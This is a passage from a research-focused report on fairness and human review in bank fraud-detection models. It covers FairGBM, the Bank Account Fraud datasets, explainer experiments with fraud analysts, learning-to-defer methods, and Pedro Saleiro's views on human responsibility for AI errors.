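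| LightGBM | 67.3% | 36.0% | 61.1% | 66.6% |
| Reweighting, grid search | 23.8% | 98.3% | 23.7% | 98.4% |
| Reweighting, random search | 38.2% | 82.2% | 37.4% | 84.6% |

With a weight of 0.75, FairGBM beats LightGBM on both measures, but the comparison favors FairGBM because the selection rule picked a fairer LightGBM model with lower recall. The columns for 0.95 are closer to a bank's real choice. There, FairGBM more than doubles fairness and loses 0.7 points of recall, a difference that is not statistically significant. This is the best evidence in the group's work that a bank can have a much fairer model with little loss of recall.

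The team did not compare FairGBM with setting separate thresholds for each age group, the kind of fix Rodolfa and colleagues had used in Los Angeles. Privacy is a weak reason to omit that comparison, since a bank already knows its applicants' ages. The test also covered only one month at one bank. The team estimated its margins of error by resampling the trained models, which does not show how much the results would vary with different applicants. FairGBM takes about twice as long to train as LightGBM and works only with gradient boosting.

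### Six artificial datasets

Outside researchers could download FairGBM but not the bank's data. Sérgio Jesus and seven colleagues, including Saleiro, addressed this with Bank Account Fraud, a set of six public datasets they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. Jesus was the paper's first author, and Saleiro was its fifth author and a contact for it.

The team started from real applications and reduced each one to 30 columns, chosen partly for their usefulness to fraud models. They added random noise and replaced exact ages and incomes with broad categories. They then trained 70 generative adversarial networks with different settings. In each network, one program generates rows and another is trained to distinguish them from the originals. The team judged the generated data by how closely its statistics matched those of the original data, and by whether fraud models trained on generated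 rows worked on real ones and vice versa. Each finished dataset has a million applications over eight months, and no row exactly matches an original.

The base dataset keeps roughly the age pattern of the original. The others each contain a deliberate bias:

| Dataset | Size of smaller or disadvantaged group | Fraud rate, that group / other group | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23% | 1.8% / 0.9% | none |
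| I | 10% | 1.1% / 1.1% | a very small group |
| II | 50% | 1.9% / 0.4% | a wide gap in fraud rates |
| III | 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | fraud is easier to recognise in the other group |
| IV | 50% | 1.7% / 0.3% in training | the gap in fraud rates disappears in the test months |
| V | 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | as in III, but only in the training months |

Jesus and colleagues trained 100 LightGBM models on each dataset without a fairness condition. On the base dataset, the models that caught the most fraud had fairness scores of about 30%, so honest older applicants were more than three times as likely to be refused as honest younger ones. Those models were often not the best choice on the other datasets, especially where the bias changed over time. The team was surprised that fairness was no worse on dataset II than on the base dataset, although the gap in fraud rates was much wider.

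The datasets are useful for comparing methods under known conditions, but they cannot show how a method would affect a bank's customers today, because fraudsters change tactics and the data is a fixed copy of eight months at one bank. Jesus and colleagues warn against using it to train a live system. The data has columns for age, income and employment status but cannot be used to study race or gender. Its labels cover only people who passed the bank's first checks, although these were minimal. The noise gives the original applicants some privacy, but methods with stronger guarantees produced data too poor to be useful.

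Feedzai also sought to patent part of the technique. TREA's patent listing, *Pedro dos Santos Saleiro*, includes an August 2023 Feedzai patent on generating datasets with a predetermined bias.

### Different biases need different remedies

In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, José Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) studied how each kind of bias affects fairness and accuracy. Saleiro was fourth of the six authors. The team assigned every application in the real account-opening data to an invented group, A or B, so that they could control how the groups differed. For each kind of bias, they made ten versions of the data, trained six types of model with 50 settings each, and examined the models that caught the most fraud at a 5% false positive rate.

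When the groups differed only in size, the models were fair on average. But when one group made up 1% of the data, the results varied widely from one version to the next, and some models were badly unfair by chance. A single good audit is therefore weak evidence that a model treats a small group fairly. The same caution applies to FairGBM's results, which come from a single test month.

When group A had two or four times the fraud rate of group B, the model refused more honest people in A but missed less of A's fraud. This was likely, given the formula linking error rates to prevalence. Pombal and colleagues could balance the error rates either by hiding the group from the model or by equalising fraud rates in the training data. Hiding the group worked partly because the team had invented it, so the other columns contained few clues to who belonged to it. In real data, other columns usually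 do contain such clues, as Saleiro had warned in the Aequitas tutorial.

When both groups had the same fraud rate but fraud in B was easier to recognise, the models refused more honest people in group A and also missed more of its fraud. Equalising fraud rates could not help because they were already equal, and hiding the group widened the gap in false positives. Random forests, which average many independently built trees, were the most unfair models in this test, although they had been the fairest in the others.

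A bank that refuses someone never finds out whether that person was a fraudster, and may later train a model on a guessed label. Wrong labels could increase or reduce unfairness. When the team relabelled honest members of group A as fraudsters, the models refused more honest people in that group. When group A did have more fraud, relabelling some of its fraudsters as honest brought the groups' error rates close to equal.

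A bank therefore needs to know why a gap exists before it chooses a remedy. Pombal and colleagues knew the cause because they had created the bias themselves. They left diagnosing bias in ordinary data to later research.

### Aequitas Flow and Feedzai's claims

*Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) combined this work with the Chicago toolkit. Saleiro was the second author, and Ghani, by then at Carnegie Mellon University, was the last. Aequitas Flow has 15 methods, including FairGBM, and covers all three stages at which a user can reduce a disparity: changing the training data, changing the training, or adjusting the scores afterwards. It comes with 11 datasets, including the Bank Account Fraud datasets.

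A user chooses the data and methods, and Aequitas Flow trains models with many settings, audits each one and plots performance against fairness. It highlights the models that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. Jesus and colleagues found that two popular alternatives, Fairlearn and AIF360, lacked such a pipeline, so users had to write much of it themselves. However, those packages can handle predictions of quantities such as income, which Aequitas Flow cannot.

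Feedzai has continued to promote this research. Bizarro's slides for *Responsible AI & The TRUST Framework* (2025) list FairGBM among the techniques the company applies and include the Aequitas fairness tree. They dismiss the supposed choice between fairness and performance ("that is not the case anymore") but give no fairness figures from live systems. They also describe the Bank Account Fraud data as transactions, when it consists of account applications. Backbase's podcast page *How fragmented banking systems became fraud's best weapon, with Feedzai’s Pedro Bizarro* (2026) presents FairGBM as optimising decisions and fairness together across age and gender.

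The published results support the more modest claim that a small trade-off between fairness and recall remains. On the bank data, FairGBM's recall fell from 66.6% to 64.7% as its fairness rose from 80% to 90%. Those results concern age, and the tests on gender used census data rather than fraud data.

Results on account applications may not hold for payments. Kamalaruban and colleagues studied gender bias in payment fraud detection. They came from Featurespace, another fraud-detection company, which funded the work, and from the universities of Cambridge and Warwick. They trained LightGBM on two synthetic datasets and did not test FairGBM or any other method for training fairer models. Removing gender from the data did not reduce the bias.

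When the models raised five false alarms for every fraud caught, they protected men and women about equally well but had different false positive rates for the two groups. The difference was easy to miss because the rates were so low. For example, 0.3% is only a tenth of a percentage point above 0.2%, but it is 50% higher. When the team allowed fewer false alarms, a gap in protection also appeared. A bank that equalises only false positives, as Feedzai did in its account-opening tests, could overlook that gap.

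Kamalaruban and colleagues also set a stricter standard. They divide the difference between two rates by the larger rate, which equals one minus Feedzai's fairness score. They call anything above 0.05 significant bias, so a model would need a fairness score of at least 95% to pass. FairGBM's score of 90% on the bank data would fail, although it passes the 80% rule that Aequitas users usually apply.

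## Human reviewers and human responsibility: research and public views

A fraud model rarely makes every decision alone. One Feedzai client, a large online retailer, scored each purchase from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approved purchases scoring below 500, about 82% of the total, and declined those above 617, about 3%. Fraud analysts reviewed the rest. Saleiro's group studied what these analysts should see on their screens, and later how a system should choose which cases to send them.

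### Do explanations help fraud analysts?

An explainer shows which inputs pushed a model's score up or down. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) tested three popular explainers at this retailer. LIME makes small changes to a case and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. SHAP divides the score among the inputs using a rule from game theory. TreeInterpreter follows the case through the model's decision trees.

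Three professional analysts reviewed 1,300 purchases from the uncertain middle range. They first saw only the purchase details, then the details and the score, and finally an explanation as well. Each explanation listed the six most influential inputs, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it. The team picked equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate purchases, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

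| What the analysts saw | Purchases | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Time per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 s |

With the score, the analysts were 25% faster but hardly better than chance. Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, although the analysts still did best with the details alone. They liked LIME least, probably because its explanations were repetitive, with one input appearing in 90% of them.

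The evidence for these findings is fairly weak. The drop in accuracy when the score appeared had a p-value of 0.08, which is significant only because the team set its significance threshold at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. The gains from explanations over the score alone were not significant even at that threshold. The stages also came in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

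Saleiro and Bizarro then joined Rodolfa and Ghani for a second experiment. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) argue that the first experiment differed too much from the analysts' real work. They recruited the same three analysts but gave them purchases they had not seen before, 500 for each condition. This time 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, the actual rate in the range that analysts review. As in their normal work, the analysts could also escalate a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague.

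The team added two sham explainers. One listed inputs at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the purchase time. If the real explainers did no better than these, any benefit would have to come from simply being shown an explanation.

The main measure was now percent dollar regret, which is the total cost of the mistakes divided by the total value of the honest purchases, so lower is better. The team valued an honest $100 purchase at $400, because it expected another $300 from the customer's later purchases. Declining that purchase by mistake cost $80, based on a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing the later $300. Approving a $100 fraudulent purchase cost $300, to cover fees, lost goods and the risk of attracting more fraudsters. The team estimated these costs from the retailer's data and the analysts' advice.

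| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Escalated | Time per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
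| With irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 81.2% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

The score now made the analysts faster and more accurate. Explanations slowed them down and brought no significant improvement on any measure, and the sham explainers did about as well as the real ones. Yet the analysts felt more confident with real explanations. They were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

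Accuracy is a poor measure of performance here. An analyst who approved every purchase would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than analysts were in any of the seven conditions. If all purchases were the same size, that analyst's regret would have been about 13%, worse than in any condition. The score improved accuracy mainly by reducing false alarms, which cost much less than missed fraud, so regret hardly changed.

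The gain in speed also depends on an assumption by Amarasinghe and colleagues, who added ten minutes to the decision time of every escalated purchase. Escalations fell by 3.7 percentage points when the analysts saw the score, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Without the added time, the averages would be roughly 44 seconds with the details only and 38 with the score.

The two studies disagree less about explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They describe the accuracy gain from explanations in the earlier study as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues had reported no significant difference between showing explanations and showing the score alone. The studies differ more on the score itself, which lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second.

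That reversal is not just an arithmetic effect of the different fraud rates. If the first experiment's error rates are applied to a sample with 15% fraud, accuracy is 77% with the details only and 72% with the score, so the score would still have lowered accuracy. The analysts may have judged purchases differently when half of them were fraudulent. They had also used the score before by the second experiment, and the first result may have been chance.

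The second experiment is the better guide to this retailer, but its three analysts, who were the retailer's entire team, are too few to show how other people would respond. The analysts got no feedback on their decisions during the test, and one told the researchers that trust in an explainer might grow with time and make reviews faster.

### Explaining a sequence of events

Some fraud models score a customer's whole history, but ordinary SHAP would attribute the whole score to the latest event. In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) adapted SHAP by replacing past events, or one input across all events, with average values and measuring how the score changes. To save computation, they grouped old events with little influence into one block. In a model that looked for stolen bank accounts, the latest event contributed only 41% of the score on average. In one case, someone had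 changed an account's settings, logged in and begun moving money. The change of settings contributed most to the score, and the latest transfer almost nothing, because the earlier events were already enough evidence. TimeSHAP also showed that the model relied heavily on customers' age, and a later bias audit found a higher false positive rate for older customers. In this case, the explainer helped the model's developers. Feedzai released the program as open source in March 2022, according to the company's *News*.

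### Sharing cases between a model and a team

The retailer sent analysts the cases where the model was unsure. This is simple, but an analyst may be just as unsure about those cases and more useful on others. Learning to defer means training a system to choose which cases it decides and which it passes to a human, based on how well each is likely to do. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, describe the standard method, in which training tries to minimise

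Σ [(1 − s) × model's error + s × (human's error + γ)]

The sum runs over all training cases. For each one, s is 1 if the system passes the case to a human and 0 otherwise, and γ is a fixed penalty for using a human.

Teams make this harder, because people have limited time. Suppose a model and two analysts have these chances of misjudging three purchases:

| Purchase | Model | Analyst A | Analyst B |
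|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 35% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 4% | 10% |

Analyst A is the best judge of all three purchases. A system that assigns each purchase separately, with no penalty for using a human, would send them all to A. If each analyst has time for only one purchase, the best plan is to give the first to A and the second to B, and leave the third to the model. That gives an average of 0.30 mistakes, compared with 0.50 if A and B swapped purchases.

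Leitão and colleagues object that existing methods ignored such limits and, more fundamentally, that they require data that is hard to get. The standard method needs a human decision on every training case to learn who is good at what, and the version for teams needs one from every member. Fraud analysts may see only 5% of purchases. If all ten members of a team reviewed the same cases, the team would get through a tenth as many. Researchers can try to predict the missing decisions, but analysts review the difficult cases, which may reveal little about how they would judge the rest.

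The standard method also trains the model and the deferral system together, so the model stops learning about cases that are likely to go to analysts. It then produces no useful score for the analysts who receive those cases, and it cannot take over if they are away. Leitão and colleagues suggest training an ordinary model first and then learning how to assign cases. Their short workshop paper has no experiments, but its objections are strong because they follow from how fraud teams already work.

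The group's later work included *FiFAR* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a fraud dataset for testing these methods because collecting human decisions is expensive. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Liébana and colleagues, 2024) addressed teams in which each person can take only a limited number of cases. In April 2025 *Scientific Data* published the group's benchmark, a dataset and testing framework for comparing ways of assigning cases. Feedzai's *Publications* lists Saleiro as the sixth of the benchmark's eight authors, although Saleiro had left the company by then. The benchmark makes methods easier to compare, but finding out whether a team makes better decisions would require a trial with working analysts.

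### Who should decide what is fair

Choosing who reviews a case is partly a technical problem, but Saleiro saw the definition of fairness as a policy decision. In the 2019 PyCon DE tutorial, he told an audience of mostly data scientists that this decision was not theirs to make. He said their job was to measure how each candidate model would affect different groups and give decision-makers a "menu of options". In the Chicago projects, the organisation that would use the model had decided what it cared about. Saleiro wanted a systematic analysis because people disagree about fairness, and without one the outcome may depend on which manager is in charge.

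Saleiro gave the example of a bank weighing the fraud it misses against the honest customers it refuses. A data scientist has no special authority to decide that trade-off. But the bank has its own interests, and the customers it refuses have no say in which option it picks.

Saleiro asked for several outside checks that could make up for some of this. External boards would review models and their effects over time, much as regulators do for food and drugs. Organisations would audit a model before accepting it from a contractor, and then regularly while using it. Saleiro also expected regulation on accountability, explainability and fairness to follow the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, and welcomed the prospect. Deleting race or gender from the data would not, in Saleiro's view, remove the need for audits.

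Saleiro did not treat human review as a guarantee of fairness either. A person who overrides a model can add bias, and an analyst's verdict on a suspicious payment may become a label used to train the next model. In the second explainer experiment, analysts who saw the score caught only 49% of the fraud they reviewed, which gives some reason to worry about this. Full automation would not solve the problem, because the true label of a refused payment stays unknown.

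### Opnova and the 2026 interview

Saleiro's current company, Opnova, sells AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) to automate repetitive IT work, such as handling employees' requests for access to systems. According to Portugal Global, he founded it with José Luís Pereira, Tiago Melo and Sinan Eren, its chief executive. In its launch announcement, published by Help Net Security as *Opnova emerges from stealth with $3.75 million in funding*, the company promised to keep its agents under human oversight, especially where mistakes could do serious harm.

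Opnova has its headquarters in the United States and its technology hub in Porto. In August 2026 it won the Global Startup Spotlight at Black Hat, a cybersecurity conference. ECO News' *Opnova IA wins Black Hat global startup contest* (2026) quotes Saleiro, Opnova's chief AI officer, as calling the prize "not an ideas or pitch award", because the judges assessed products already in use.

The figures on customers and savings come from the company. Saleiro told ECO News that more than a dozen banks were using the product and that a similar number were in late negotiations. The largest client is one of the 40 biggest American banks, where Opnova expects to help save 11,500 hours of manual work a year, roughly the working time of six full-time employees. Saleiro said the company had 20 staff and had raised $5 million so far.

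On 2 November 2026 the Portuguese business newspaper *Jornal de Negócios* published an interview with Saleiro. According to its headline and summary, he sees an attempt to excuse AI companies from responsibility and thinks that large companies promote the idea that the technology is too complex for even the best minds to understand. He responds that accidents will happen and that there is always human responsibility.

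This is consistent with the 2019 tutorial, in which Saleiro said that models used for decisions will almost always make errors and that people must decide which errors matter most. Saleiro also complained that engineers and managers tended to change the subject when asked how their systems affected people in practice. In both years, Saleiro treated a model's complexity or imperfection as a reason for people to take more responsibility for it.

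In 2019, however, Saleiro was mainly concerned with the organisations that use models, while his 2026 criticism is of the companies that make them. The two positions are compatible if developers must understand and disclose what a model does and users are responsible for how they use it. But a developer could also misuse the "menu of options" to avoid blame by saying that the customer chose. Saleiro's public statements do not make clear how to divide responsibility when both have contributed to an accident. This question also matters for Opnova and its banks. His remark about accidents is not evidence of a view on catastrophic AI risk, since an accident could be as ordinary as a wrongly blocked payment.
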